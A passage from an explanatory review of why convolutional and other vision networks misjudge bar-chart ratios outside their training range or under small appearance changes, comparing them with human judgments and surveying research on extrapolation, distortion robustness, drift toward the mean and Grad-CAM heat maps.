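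The number of distinct training values also seems to matter. The 28 lowest bins and the three coverage bins are about equally far from the test values, but training on the 28 bins gave a lower error. With more values, and therefore many more pairs of heights, a network may learn a better rule, whose error grows more slowly outside the training range. These comparisons are approximate because the distances are expected values and each condition had only five runs per chart type.

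The distance also depends on the scale used to measure it. Heights of 5 and 10 pixels are as far apart as heights of 75 and 80, but the same error in pixels has very different effects on the ratio.

### Short bars are hard in any case

If a network misjudges the shorter bar by one pixel, its estimate of the ratio changes by 1/H, where H is the height of the taller bar in pixels. The change is 10 percentage points when the taller bar is 10 pixels high, and 1.25 points when it is 80. Even a network that measured every bar equally well would therefore make larger ratio errors on short bars.

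In the height experiment, the networks' error rose when the taller bar was 15 pixels high or less. In the ratio experiment, it rose when both marked bars were 25 pixels high or less.

The researchers also offer an explanation based on the pooling layers in CNNs, which shrink the image by merging neighbouring positions. Pooling helps a network recognise an object wherever it appears, but it can discard the detail that distinguishes a bar of 6 pixels from one of 7. VGG19 halves the width and height of the image five times, so a chart of 100 by 100 pixels becomes a grid of 3 by 3 positions. Any detail the network uses to measure a short bar has to be preserved in the values stored at those positions.

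Another possible explanation is that the shortest bars lie at the end of the scale. Random and far-from-test sampling often leave out the lowest heights, so some short test bars fall outside the training range. The lowest-only networks, which trained on many short bars, did not show the increase, but this result fits equally well with the idea that short bars need more practice.

The researchers trained networks on only the highest values and compared them with the lowest-only networks to separate the effect of short bars from that of leaving the training range. If leaving the range were the only cause, the two sets of errors should mirror each other. They did for ratios, but for heights the errors were larger on the side with short bars, so shortness also adds to the error. The researchers suggest larger images as one remedy, since every bar would then take up more pixels.

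### Values just outside the range

Cui and colleagues tested values closer to their training range of 10 to 93. The test values ran from 1 to 9 and from 94 to 100, so none was more than nine units outside that range.

Errors rose enormously all the same. The MLAE had been below −1.9 on familiar values, a typical error of about a tenth of a percentage point. On the new values it was above 4.0 for types 1 and 3, the grouped charts, which means misses of more than 16 points and is close to guessing. For types 2 and 4, which compare segments in two stacked columns, the MLAE stayed below 2.0, or less than about 4 points. Even that is roughly 30 times the error on familiar values if it was near the upper limit. (People also did worse on these values.)

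High accuracy inside the training range did not prevent large errors outside it. These networks were ResNet152s trained with AdamW, and on familiar charts they were about ten times as accurate as the VGG19 networks in the sampling experiments. Yet their typical error on grouped charts with new values was larger than the roughly nine points that VGG19 averaged on heights far above its training range. The two studies differ too much for a close comparison, but the error is evidently not always small, even when values are only a few units outside the training range.

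Part of the reason is that the new values also produce new ratios. The smallest possible ratio in training was 10/93, or about 11%. When a test chart pairs a bar from the low range with one from the high range, the ratio is at most 9/94, or just under 10%. If the program drew values evenly from both ranges, about half of the test charts would pair bars this way, and both their ratios and their heights would fall outside the training range.

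About another third would pair two bars from the low range, where the small-bar effect is strongest. The images were 150 pixels high, including the title and labels, so one unit of value was at most 1.5 pixels high. For values of 3 and 7, the right answer is 43%, but misreading the 3 as a 4 changes it to 57%.

These difficulties do not account for the size of the error on grouped charts. A network that misread every new value as the nearest familiar one, taking 5 for 10 and 97 for 93, would be badly wrong when both bars were short but only slightly wrong on most other charts. Under the same assumption about how the program drew the values, its typical error would be about 6 points, well below the real networks' 16 or more. The real networks apparently gave worse answers than they would have by substituting the nearest familiar values.

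The better results on stacked charts may come from familiar segment lengths more than from the networks' understanding of the charts. Cui and colleagues scaled the values in each stack by the stack's total, so a segment's drawn length depends on its neighbours. A value of 97 stacked with 95, 96, 98 and 5 takes up about a quarter of the column, as many training segments did. Only the segment with the value 5, at about 1% of the column, is shorter than anything in training. Many stacked test charts could therefore have contained marked segments of familiar lengths even though the underlying numbers were new. But in a grouped chart, every value outside the training range produces a bar of unfamiliar height.

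## What happens when only the appearance changes?

A test chart can show values like those in the training charts and still look different from all of them. Some changes in appearance, such as an outline one pixel thicker, raise a network's error most of the way to the level of random guessing, even though the right answer stays the same. Others, such as a larger title, make almost no difference. People's accuracy depends much less on appearance.

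### Lines in unfamiliar places

The first evidence came from the simple drawings that Haehn and colleagues used alongside their bar charts. In one task, VGG19 estimated the length of a line. The researchers widened the task in steps. At first only the length varied. Then the line could also sit higher or lower in the image, then also further left or right, and finally it could also vary in thickness. They trained networks at each step and tested them at every step, which gives a grid of 16 MLAE scores:

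| Test drawings | Trained on length only | Vertical position added | Horizontal position added | Thickness added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only length varies | −0.73 | −0.79 | −0.58 | −0.52 |
| Vertical position varies too | 2.54 | −0.65 | −0.50 | −0.30 |
| Horizontal position varies too | 3.88 | 3.30 | −0.42 | −0.32 |
| Thickness varies too | 3.66 | 3.35 | 3.29 | −0.40 |

Each column is one kind of training, and each row is one test. On the diagonal from top left to bottom right, the training and test drawings vary in the same ways. Tests below the diagonal contain variation that was missing from training, while those above it contain less variation than training did.

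The networks in the first column trained on lines that never moved. When the test lines stayed in place too, their typical error was about 0.5% of the range of possible lengths. It rose to nearly 6% when the lines could move up and down, and to nearly 15% when they could also move sideways. Random guessing would give about 28%.

Networks can learn to handle moving lines if they train on them. Those that trained on all the variation scored −0.40 on the most varied drawings, an error of about 0.6%. They were also nearly as accurate on the simplest drawings as networks trained only on those (−0.52 against −0.73). The extra variety did not require more data, since each training set contained 60,000 drawings.

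Haehn and colleagues rejected their hypothesis that networks would cope with slight variations of a task they had learned. VGG19 showed the same pattern when it estimated a spot's position on a scale, a shape's area or a patch's darkness, but the size of the effect differed between tasks. Networks trained on shapes in one place scored 1.56 for area when the shapes could move in both directions, an error of about 3%. For darkness the score was 2.05, an error of about 4%.

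One possible reason is that a network can estimate area or darkness by adding up dark pixels, and the sum is the same wherever the shape lies. This method would also work for the length of a line of constant thickness, but the large errors suggest that the networks trained on length did not rely on it. If the training lines always started at the same height, a network could determine a line's length from the row where it ended, but that rule fails when the line moves up or down.

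A sideways shift can reduce a convolutional network's accuracy even though the network applies the same filters everywhere. In these networks, the filters' outputs go to a final set of layers that has separate weights for each part of the image, so a line in a new place reaches weights that training never adjusted for lines.

### The GRAPE charts

Cui and colleagues tested many more kinds of change on their colour charts. Their dataset, GRAPE (for "graphical perception"), contains 766,000 charts made with Vega-Lite, a system that draws a chart from a list of settings. Of these, 500,000 were generated by the same procedure as the training charts, 100,000 for each of the five chart types. They include the training, validation and in-distribution test charts. Typical errors on the in-distribution test were about a tenth of a percentage point.

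Each of the other 266,000 charts differs from the training charts in one of nine properties:

- Three belong to the chart as a whole: the title's position, the title's size and the background colour.
- Four belong to the bars but have no bearing on the ratio: bar width, bar colour, outline width and outline colour.
- Two matter for the task: the lengths of the bars and the position of the dots that mark the two bars to compare.

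The researchers altered the properties in steps, with 1,000 charts for each step and chart type. Titles were centred in the training charts, and for the test the researchers moved them left or right by 15%, 30% or 45% of the image's width. The training charts already used the brightest background colours and the darkest outline colours, so the researchers could only darken the backgrounds and lighten the outlines. They changed outline width by only one pixel in either direction, to keep the bars from overlapping. They moved the dots up or down in grouped charts and sideways in stacked charts, so that the dots still marked the same bars.

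Changing the bar lengths is a range shift, and it produced the large errors on values below 10 and above 93. The other eight changes affect only the appearance.

### Which changes mattered

The networks coped with some of these changes and failed badly on others:

| Altered property | Effect on the networks' error |
|---|---|
| Title size | Almost none |
| Title position | Almost none, except for types 2 and 5 with the title at the far left |
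| Bar colour and outline colour | Little for small changes, more for large ones, mainly in stacked charts |
| Background colour | MLAE of about 4.0 for all types once the background was 15 units darker |
| Bar width | Large, even for small changes in either direction |
| Outline width | Large for a single pixel, with type 2 going from about −2.5 to 4.0 |
| Dot position | Large for small changes, except for type 2 |

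On type 2 charts, one extra pixel of outline raised the typical error from about 0.05 to about 16 percentage points, making it about 300 times as large.

Counting the outline as part of the bar would not explain errors this large. For marked segments of 15 and 25 pixels, the correct ratio is 60%. If the thicker outline made each segment look one pixel taller, the network would answer 16/26, or about 62%. Thinner outlines hurt accuracy as much as thicker ones, so the cause can't be that thick outlines hide something.

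The background result is equally hard to explain by missing information, because the researchers kept the bars, outlines and background of every chart distinguishable. Lightness runs from 0 for black to 100 for white, so a drop of 15 units is roughly the difference between white paper and light grey paper. The researchers suggest the background has such a large effect because it fills so much of the image. That would also fit the weaker effect of the bar and outline colours, which cover fewer pixels.

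A network can seem stable when the dots move because it ignores them. In type 2 charts, the bars to compare are always the two bottom segments, so the network doesn't need the dots. Cui and colleagues think this is why moving the dots did no harm there. In the other types, the marked bars vary from chart to chart, and the network has to use the dots to find them. Its error on those types rose sharply when a dot moved a little, although the dot still marked the same bar.

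The title results show that a property that stays constant in training doesn't always cause trouble when it changes. Titles were always centred in the training charts, yet moving them was mostly harmless. An outline, unlike a title, lies at the top of the bar, the part of the image a network would have to use to measure the height. But nearness to the bars doesn't explain everything, since moving the title to the far left raised the error on two of the stacked types. The researchers had not expected this, and it would be hard to predict from the training data alone.

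The five network types had similar accuracy on familiar charts but very different accuracy on altered ones. Their in-distribution scores did not indicate which networks would be fragile or which alterations would affect them.

### People on the same charts

Cui and colleagues then gave the task to 120 people in a laboratory. Testing each person on every step of every property would have required far too many charts, so they split the study into two phases.

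In the first phase, 100 people worked in five groups, one for each chart type. Each person judged five unaltered charts and then versions of those charts with the largest change in each of eight properties, 45 charts in all. The researchers left out title size because it had hardly affected the networks. They then chose the three combinations of chart type and property that had affected people most. In the second phase, 20 new people each judged 75 charts covering every step of those three combinations. The researchers reasoned that if people coped with these changes, they would also cope with the rest.

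On unaltered charts, people were significantly less accurate than the networks for every chart type. On some altered charts, such as those with lighter outlines, people were more accurate than the networks. The researchers had hypothesized that people would be less accurate on standard charts and more stable under changes. They accepted the first hypothesis in part and the second in full.

To compare stability, they subtracted the score on unaltered charts from the score on altered ones:

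ΔMLAE = MLAE(altered) − MLAE(unaltered)

People had smaller deviations than the networks at every step in the second phase. Changes to bar length affected them significantly more than changes to the other seven properties. For the networks, the deviations differed significantly between every pair of properties. Consistent with these results, most participants said in interviews that they had not noticed the alterations and that a ratio was hard to judge when the two bars were very different or very similar in length.

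The deviation measure favours people because the MLAE is logarithmic. Suppose an alteration adds one percentage point to everyone's typical error. A network that used to miss by 0.05 points now misses by 1.05, and its MLAE rises by about 2.7. A person who used to miss by 2.5 points now misses by 3.5, and their MLAE rises by only 0.5. The network looks far less stable by this measure, although both got worse by the same amount and the network is still more accurate. The reversal in absolute accuracy is better evidence, because a network with a typical error of 16 points has lost its advantage over a person who misses by two or three.

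The design may also have made people look steadier than they are. Each participant judged the same five charts repeatedly in different styles. Someone who recognised a chart could repeat an earlier answer instead of judging it again, which would keep the deviation small. Earlier answers would not help once the bar lengths changed, so memory might explain part of the difference between the results for bar length and those for the other properties. Using new charts for every condition would show whether it does. But memory could not make anyone's first estimate more accurate, so it can't explain why people did better than the networks on some altered charts.

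The study can't rank the eight appearance changes by importance, because their steps have no common scale. Nothing makes one pixel of outline equal to 15 units of lightness or to 15% of the image's width. Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, point out the same problem in tests with distorted photographs. They propose measuring each distortion by its effect on people:

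Δ = (L(distorted) − L(undistorted)) / s

Here L is people's average accuracy on a logit scale, which is log(p/(1 − p)) for a proportion p of correct answers, and s is the standard deviation of that accuracy on undistorted images. A score near zero means that people find the distorted images hardly any harder than the undistorted ones, and a large negative score means much harder. This score, called Glass's Δ, puts the effects of blur, noise and low contrast on one scale.

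Chart studies have not used this scale, but the same idea applies to them. Most participants never noticed the changes in the charts' appearance, so most of the changes would probably count as small. Yet several of them caused the networks to make errors as large as they made with unfamiliar bar lengths, the only kind of change that clearly made the task harder for people.

### The same failure in photographs

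Cui and colleagues had expected these problems because of an earlier experiment on object recognition. *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues, 2018) compared people and CNNs on photographs with twelve kinds of distortion, including blur, rotation, low contrast and random noise. In a laboratory, participants saw each photograph for a fifth of a second, then chose one of 16 categories, such as dog, car or chair. Guessing would be right 6.25% of the time. Participants gave 82,880 answers in total.

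Three networks trained on ordinary photographs did about as well as people when only the colours changed. They did worse than people on everything else, slightly on low-contrast images and by a wide margin under noise, blur and rotation. Under strong noise, one of them classified almost every image as a bottle.

The researchers next trained new networks on the distorted photographs themselves. Networks that specialised in one distortion beat people by a large margin on that distortion, but the training rarely helped with others. The clearest case involves two kinds of noise that look much alike to people. Uniform noise makes each pixel randomly lighter or darker, and salt-and-pepper noise turns randomly chosen pixels black or white. A network that had trained on either one was close to guessing on the other. (The researchers had no formal human data for salt-and-pepper noise, only informal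 comparisons suggesting that people find the two about equally hard.)

Networks trained on several distortions can still fail on a new one. Geirhos and colleagues tested whether a single distortion gives a network too little reason to learn anything general. They trained two networks on every kind of image in the training experiment except one, leaving out uniform noise for one network and salt-and-pepper noise for the other. Both networks became accurate on all eight kinds of image they had trained on, but their accuracy on the missing noise was only about 11% to 14%. A network of the same design trained only on that noise reached more than 70%, so the images still contained enough information to recognise the objects.

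These results show the same pattern as the line-length grid. A network handles the kinds of variation it trained on well, but may fail on a new kind even after training on several others. The problem also occurs in object recognition, so it is not limited to simple drawings or tasks with a numerical answer.

The conclusion about noise turned out to depend on how strong the noise was. In *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020) found that training with random noise also helped networks handle corruptions absent from training. They note that the 2018 experiments had used "vastly higher noise severities", and they treated the strength of the noise as a setting to tune. They also left half of the images in each batch clean and began with a network that could already recognise ordinary photographs, whereas the 2018 networks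 started from random weights. The two results are compatible, because the 2018 experiment shows only that training on many strong distortions can fail to prepare a network for another strong one.

### What newer tests have changed

Distortions such as blur and noise no longer reliably test networks on unfamiliar images, as they did in 2018, because many newer networks have trained on enormous collections of web images. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) searched one of these collections, LAION, and easily found images with the standard test distortions. A network that scores well on those distortions may therefore have trained on similar images. The team, which includes Geirhos, designed six artificial distortions that should be rare even on the web and tested 58 vision models and 19 people on them.

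In 2018 people were well ahead of models on most unfamiliar distortions, but the best models later matched or beat the best person. Models and people were about equal on three distortions that break up the image, although people were still ahead when one of these was at its strongest. The models were far more accurate than people when stickers or geometric shapes covered parts of the object, or when a checkerboard pattern changed the brightness.

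Training on the exact distortion still made a large difference. The researchers took a large vision transformer trained on web images and trained it further on photographs with the six distortions. The table shows its accuracy in percent, averaged over five strengths of each distortion.

| Distortion | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Mosaic: small pictures of similar colour replace tiles of the image | 45.2 | 80.6 |
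| Vertical lines: bent vertical strokes replace the image | 51.2 | 93.6 |
| Glitched: strips and colour channels shift sideways | 69.8 | 96.8 |
| Luminance checkerboard: squares alternate in brightness | 88.2 | 97.8 |
| Geometric shapes: overlapping figures cover the image | 64.4 | 89.8 |
| Stickers: patches of other images cover the object | 24.6 | 67.4 |
| None | 99.8 | 99.2 |

Even before the extra training, the model scored well above the 6.25% expected from guessing. It failed less badly than the 2018 networks, which scored 11% to 14%, although the distortions differ too much for an exact comparison. Accuracy on undistorted photographs hardly changed, so the gains must come from training on the distortions themselves. For stickers and vertical lines, the gains exceeded 40 percentage points. Broad training has made vision models much better at handling unfamiliar images, but they still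 handle a distortion considerably better when they have been trained on it.

High accuracy on distorted images also doesn't mean a network makes the same mistakes as people. Caglar, Mediano and Lin (2026), in *Directional Confusions Reveal Divergent Inductive Biases*, reanalysed the 2018 answers and counted lopsided confusions, such as calling cats dogs more often than calling dogs cats. People showed some imbalance in 71% of category pairs, but it was usually slight. The specialist networks showed some in 50%. They were more accurate than people overall, which may explain some of the gap, since a network that makes fewer errors has fewer chances to show an imbalance. But the three networks trained on ordinary photographs were about as accurate as people, and they showed imbalances in even fewer pairs, about 45%. Their imbalances were also much stronger, because they put many different objects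 into the same few categories.

There is some evidence that newer models are less sensitive to irrelevant changes in charts. Niu, Zhu and Che (2026), in *Inside VLM Chart Reading*, tested two vision-language models, which take both images and text as input, on reading the value of a single bar. Both were right about 97% of the time, and edits unrelated to that bar changed whether the answer was correct in fewer than 1% of cases. These were plain charts with a fixed layout, so the test provides little evidence about backgrounds or outlines. *ChartAB* (2025) covers more of the design and reports that such models cope better with new colours than with changes in text style or legend position. The CNNs had the opposite weakness, since the size of the title barely affected them but they failed when the background became slightly darker.

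## Why do the errors take this form?

The mean squared error measures only errors on training charts, so two rules that agree on those charts have the same training error, however much they disagree elsewhere. The training answers alone therefore cannot explain what a network outputs for an unfamiliar chart. The output also depends on the network's architecture, the optimiser and the way an image encodes the height of a bar.

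### Many rules fit the same charts

Suppose no training chart has a ratio above 0.52. One rule divides the shorter bar's height by the taller bar's, and another does the same but caps its answer at 0.52. Both are exactly right on every training chart, and would be on any number of new charts drawn from the same range. But when the true ratio is 0.90, the first rule gives 0.90 and the capped rule gives 0.52.

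*Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues, 2026) compares two formulas, x² and 4^(x−1). Both equal 1 at x = 1 and 4 at x = 2, and at x = 1.5 they equal 2.25 and 2. Noisy measurements taken between 1 and 2 may not be enough to distinguish them, but at x = 10 the formulas give 100 and 262,144.

The same paper proves a limit on how well any method can choose between two such rules. Let ε be the typical (root mean square) difference between the rules inside the training range, n the number of training examples and σ the size of the random noise in the answers. In the less favourable of the two cases, the chance of choosing the right rule is at most

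Φ(√n × ε / 2σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the rules agree perfectly inside the range, ε is 0 and the limit is Φ(0) = 1/2, the same as tossing a coin. The limit also covers validation and held-out tests that use the same range. Division and capped division are a case of this kind, so neither exact answers nor a larger training set can separate them.

If the rules differ slightly inside the training range, noise-free data can in principle distinguish them, but training may still produce the wrong one. Aguilar and colleagues trained a small network on noise-free values of the sine function between −π and π and tested it between π and 3π. Its error was 0.3% inside the training range and 156% outside. A network with the same architecture, given the sine and cosine of x as inputs instead of x, had an error of 0.3% in both ranges. These inputs take the same values in both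 ranges, so the network did not have to extrapolate.

More training data usually improves a network's fit within the range the data covers, but it doesn't determine the network's output beyond that range. *Exactness at Inference* shows this with small networks that approximate x² with connected straight lines. More examples between −3 and 3 cut the error there almost tenfold, mainly by better placing the points where the lines meet. This may be why the ResNet152 networks, which were about ten times as accurate as VGG19 on familiar charts, still failed on bars a few units outside their training range.

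### How training settles on one rule

When many rules fit equally well, the optimiser affects which one the network ends up with. As an illustration, consider a simple model that reports the height of a bar from two measurements, the height h and the number of dark pixels a:

estimate = w₁h + w₂a

If every training bar is two pixels wide, a is always 2h, and the model is exactly right whenever w₁ + 2w₂ = 1. Suppose both weights start at zero. Under SGD, w₂ changes twice as fast as w₁ because a is twice as large as h. Without weight decay, AdamW takes equally large steps for both weights.

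| How the weights arise | w₁ | w₂ | Estimate for a bar 10 high and 2 wide | Estimate for a bar 10 high and 3 wide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 0.2 | 0.4 | 10 | 14 |
| AdamW | 0.33 | 0.33 | 10 | 13.3 |
| Height alone | 1 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

All three versions fit the training bars perfectly. Neither optimiser finds the rule that ignores width, because nothing in the training data favours it. Real networks have millions of weights and start from random values, so they can fit the same charts in many more ways.

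Architecture also affects the form of the errors. VGG19 and the ResNets use the ReLU activation function, which turns negative values into zero and leaves positive values unchanged. A network with this activation computes a function made of linear pieces, and the function continues in a straight line beyond the last point where two pieces meet.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, found that a network's outputs become nearly linear almost as soon as its inputs leave the training range. When they multiplied the inputs by larger and larger factors, straight lines fitted to the outputs outside that range accounted for more than 99% of the variation. They also proved that the outputs of two-layer networks approach a straight line, under the idealised assumptions of infinite width and very small training steps. Such networks failed to extrapolate squares, cosines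 and square roots, but extrapolated linear functions well, provided that the training inputs varied in every direction.

A small change to the architecture can produce a different error. In *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025) trained small ReLU networks on a sine wave, a straight line and a parabola. Beyond the training data, the standard networks continued the trend from its edge. When the researchers added a single layer normalisation step, which rescales a layer's values to a fixed average and spread for each input, the outputs soon levelled off.

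Ziomek and colleagues also proved that low training error alone does not guarantee bounded outputs far from the data. Even with layer normalisation, some weights that minimise the error give arbitrarily large outputs there. The guarantee of bounded outputs holds only for networks that start from the usual random weights and are trained by gradient descent.

### What happens with images

In those experiments the input was a number, or a short list of numbers, that could grow without limit. Schott and colleagues used images instead. They trained more than 2,000 models, using 17 approaches, to estimate the settings behind each image, such as an object's size, position and colour. The approaches included ordinary CNNs, much deeper networks, networks already trained on photographs, and networks first trained without labels.

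The images came from four collections. dSprites contains simple flat shapes, and Shapes3D shows an object in a coloured room. CelebGlow contains artificial faces that vary in age, smile and hair colour. MPI3D contains photographs of an object on a robotic arm, as well as a computer-drawn version.

The researchers split each dataset into training and test images in four ways. One split was random and tested in-distribution performance. The other three tested composition (familiar values in new combinations), interpolation and extrapolation. Training used about 30% of the images. For extrapolation on MPI3D, the training set left out the last of six object colours, the last of three camera heights, the last of three background colours and the last four of 40 positions along each of two axes. Every test image had at least one of these missing values.

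They measured accuracy with

R² = 1 − (mean squared error / variance of the true values)

A perfect score is 100%. A score of 0 means that the squared error is as large as the variance, and a negative score means that it is larger. The ordinary CNN scored as follows, in percent:

| Images | Random | Composition | Interpolation | Extrapolation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D, photographs | 99.8 | 34.7 | 26.3 | 18.3 |
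| MPI3D, computer-drawn | 99.5 | 23.0 | 18.0 | −26.0 |
| dSprites, with rotations below 90° | 100.0 | 53.3 | 99.7 | 78.4 |
| Shapes3D | 100.0 | 100.0 | 97.3 | 48.9 |
| CelebGlow | 95.4 | 75.9 | 86.9 | 57.9 |

The CNN did even worse on drawings of the MPI3D scenes than on photographs of them, so its failure on MPI3D does not depend on using photographs. On the photographs, the scores for interpolation and extrapolation are too close to rank, because each varied by 10 points or more between training runs. On the other collections, interpolation was much easier than extrapolation.

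Part of the MPI3D test may be impossible to pass. The dataset numbers its object colours from 0 to 5. Unless the numbers follow a visible order, a network can't tell from pictures of the first five colours that the sixth should be numbered 5. Position doesn't have this problem, because its order is visible.

When only one setting lay outside the training range, the errors were mostly confined to that setting. The networks estimated the others about as accurately as on the random split, although with more variation. For example, a network could misjudge the position of an object that stood farther to the right than any in training, but still get its colour right. An unfamiliar value therefore does not necessarily disrupt everything the network computes from the image.

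Schott and colleagues also trained a small network to take the true settings as numbers and output the same numbers. It scored at least 99.9% on every extrapolation split. Xu and colleagues likewise found that ReLU networks can extrapolate linear functions. The hard part is turning pixels into a number that keeps rising correctly beyond the training range.

### Ceilings and drift towards the mean

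Schott and colleagues found that estimates of unseen values tend to move towards the average value in training. They measured this with a ratio of distances:

r = |estimate − training mean| / |true value − training mean|

A correct estimate gives r = 1, and an estimate equal to the training mean gives r = 0. For networks trained with labels, most values of r lay between 0 and 1, so the estimates were closer to the training mean than the true values were.

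In a hypothetical example, the training ratios run from 0.06 to 0.52, with a mean of 0.29, and the true ratio of a test chart is 0.90.

| What the estimates do above 0.52 | Estimate | Error | Distance ratio r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise at the right rate | 0.90 | 0 | 1 |
| Rise at 60% of the right rate | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.75 |
| Stop at 0.52 (a ceiling) | 0.52 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Return to the training mean | 0.29 | 0.61 | 0 |

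(For the ceiling, the error and r are equal only by coincidence.)

A ceiling produces an error that grows in a straight line. With a limit of 0.52, a true ratio of 0.60 gives an error of 0.08, a ratio of 0.70 gives 0.18 and a ratio of 0.90 gives 0.38. But any estimate that rises too slowly has the same effect. If s is the rate at which the estimates rise, with 1 being correct and 0 a ceiling, the error is

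(1 − s) × (true ratio − 0.52)

The almost linear errors behind the knee-shaped curve in *A Rigorous Behavior Assessment of CNNs Using a Data-Domain Sampling Regime* therefore do not prove that VGG19 reached a ceiling. Its average error above the training range was less than half what a ceiling would have caused. This corresponds to a rate of roughly 0.6 or more, so VGG19 probably behaved as in the second row of the table.

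The same kind of network produced accurate estimates up to 0.99 after training on the full range, so the architecture did not impose a ceiling either. Strict ceilings do occur in other models. Aguilar and colleagues gave TabPFN, a pretrained network for tables of data, examples of x² with x between 1 and 2 as part of its input, without changing its weights. Its answers for larger x stayed within the range of the example answers.

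The distance ratio r lies between 0 and 1 whether the estimates rise slowly, reach a ceiling or partly return to the mean, so it can't be used to tell these cases apart. The correlation between the estimates and the true values is better evidence. It would be positive for a slow rise, zero for a ceiling and negative for a return, where higher true values tend to go with lower estimates. In three of the four collections it was −0.48 or lower for the unseen values, which supports a return. The evidence is weaker for settings such as camera height on MPI3D, where training left out only one value, so there was no range over which an estimate could rise or fall.

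Different networks also made similar mistakes. In the same three collections, the correlation between any two models' estimates was at least 0.57, and it was usually highest between models with the same architecture. Many rules fit the training data, but networks learn a fairly narrow range of them.

### Why unfamiliar images can lead to average answers

In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) offer an explanation for the pull towards the mean. They found that as test inputs became less like the training data, a network's outputs often moved towards the best single answer it could give if it had to ignore its input. For squared error, this answer is the training mean, because the sum of (c − yᵢ)² over all the training answers yᵢ is smallest when c is their average. They saw this pattern in eight image or text datasets and with three kinds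 of loss.

The proposed mechanism involves the network's weights and biases. Each layer multiplies its input φ by a table of weights W, adds a list of constants b (the biases) and applies the activation function, giving ReLU(Wφ + b). Training adapts W to the ways in which the training images vary. An unfamiliar image often differs from them in other ways, to which W responds weakly, so Wφ is smaller than it would be for a training image. This reduction grows from layer to layer until the output depends largely on the biases, which are the same for every image.

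Kang and colleagues checked these steps on rotated digits and noisy photographs. The values that depended on the image shrank in the later layers, and the biases alone produced an output close to the best constant answer.

One exception was a network that estimated people's ages from photographs. Blurring the faces moved its estimates towards the constant answer, but adding speckled noise moved them away from it, towards higher ages. The researchers suggest that the network had used uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles.

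These experiments mostly changed how the input looked, on the assumption that the right answers were distributed much as in training, so they are more relevant to darker backgrounds or thicker outlines than to taller bars. On darker backgrounds, Cui and colleagues found errors close to the level of guessing. Either a partial return to the mean or widely scattered estimates could produce errors of this size. Plotting the individual estimates against the true ratios would show which had happened.

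A formula for very wide networks helps to reconcile the return to the mean with the straight lines of Xu and colleagues. After training, the average output of such networks for an image x is

f(x) = c₁K(x, x₁) + c₂K(x, x₂) + … + cₙK(x, xₙ)

where x₁ to xₙ are the training images and the numbers c₁ to cₙ depend on their right answers. K(x, xᵢ) measures how strongly a training step on image xᵢ changes the output for x. If K keeps growing as the input moves away from the training data, the output can grow without limit. With layer normalisation K stays bounded, and so does the output. If x has little in common with any training image, all the terms can be small and the output contains little information about x.

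*On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (2026) applied a similarity measure of this kind to a network trained on the digits 0 to 4. Images of those digits formed clear groups, but images of 5 to 9 remained mixed together. The predictions also got worse as the distance between the test images and the training images increased.

Bar charts fall between the two cases. Their pixel values stay within the familiar range from black to white, so nothing grows without limit as it did in the experiments with single numbers. But a chart with a high ratio shares most of its features with the training charts, which may be why VGG19's estimates kept rising instead of returning to the mean.

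### Familiar ratios at unfamiliar heights

The networks in the height experiment trained on almost every ratio, and only the heights of the marked bars were new to them. Their errors therefore need an explanation other than a limit on the answers.

If a network received the two heights as numbers, it would extrapolate more easily. Doubling both numbers leaves their ratio unchanged, so the network could be right beyond the training range if its output stayed constant as both heights grew in proportion. In an image, doubling the heights turns other pixels from white to black rather than doubling any pixel value.

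Schott and colleagues suggest a similar reason for the good results on Shapes3D. A new colour changes the values of the same pixels, whereas moving an object sideways changes which pixels it covers. Changing a bar's height also changes which pixels the bar covers.

Suppose that in training the marked bars always stand in the same columns and are never taller than 45 pixels. The pixels above that height in those columns are then always white, apart from any added noise, so the network has no examples showing how its answer should change when they turn black. Xu and colleagues tested an abstract version of this problem by keeping one input constant during training and letting it vary in the test. The networks extrapolated badly, even though the function was linear, a kind they could otherwise handle.

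A CNN has some protection against this because the unmarked bars had random heights, so its shared filters could adapt to tall bars in other columns. But as with the lines that moved sideways, training never adjusted the final layers' weights for a tall bar in a marked position.

If a network treated every marked bar above 45 pixels as 45 pixels high, it would answer 40/45, or 89%, for bars of 40 and 80 pixels, instead of 50%. Its average error over all pairs whose taller bar exceeded 45 pixels would be about 16 percentage points. A network that always answered with the average ratio would miss by about 23 points. VGG19 missed by about 9 points, so the extra height must have affected its answers, though not by the right amount.

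One possible reason is that VGG19 reduces the chart to a grid of 3 by 3 positions. A bar of 55 pixels may then affect some of the same positions as a bar of 45. Comparing the errors of otherwise similar networks with finer and coarser final grids would test this.

### Shortcuts and heat maps

A network may also fail because it has learned a shortcut, a rule that gives the right answers on the training distribution without computing the intended quantity. A shortcut could explain why a property with no bearing on the ratio, such as the background colour, has such a large effect. Not every failure outside the training range involves a shortcut, however. Capped division, for example, compares both bars correctly up to 0.52 and still fails at 0.90.

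Cui and colleagues looked for shortcuts with Grad-CAM, a method that makes a heat map of the regions that appear to influence an output. In its standard form, it works as follows:

1. It takes the grids of values that the last convolutional layer produces for an image.
2. For each grid, it calculates how much the output would change if the values rose slightly, and averages the result over all positions.
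3. It multiplies each grid by this average, adds the grids together and sets negative totals to zero.
4. It enlarges the result to the size of the image.

The researchers marked the brightest region of each map and measured its overlap with the two target bars. They divided the area shared by the region and the bars by the total area the two covered together, giving a score from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match. The average score was close to 0 on type 1 charts, whether familiar or altered. In the example maps, only the type 2 network highlighted the target bars, which are always the bottom segments in type 2 charts. A slight change in bar width could also alter a map dramatically.

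On familiar charts, the networks must be using information from the marked bars to estimate the ratio, even if the heat map is dark there and may suggest that they used the wrong parts of the chart. When the bars have random heights, the title, the axis and the other bars don't contain enough information to estimate the ratio to within a tenth of a percentage point.

Such a map can mislead. Each position in a deep network's last layer combines information from a large part of the image, so a bright region shows where that layer represents the information, which may be far from where the information came from. The standard method also removes negative contributions. Because the taller bar is the denominator, increasing its height lowers the ratio. Some of the evidence about that bar could therefore disappear from the map.

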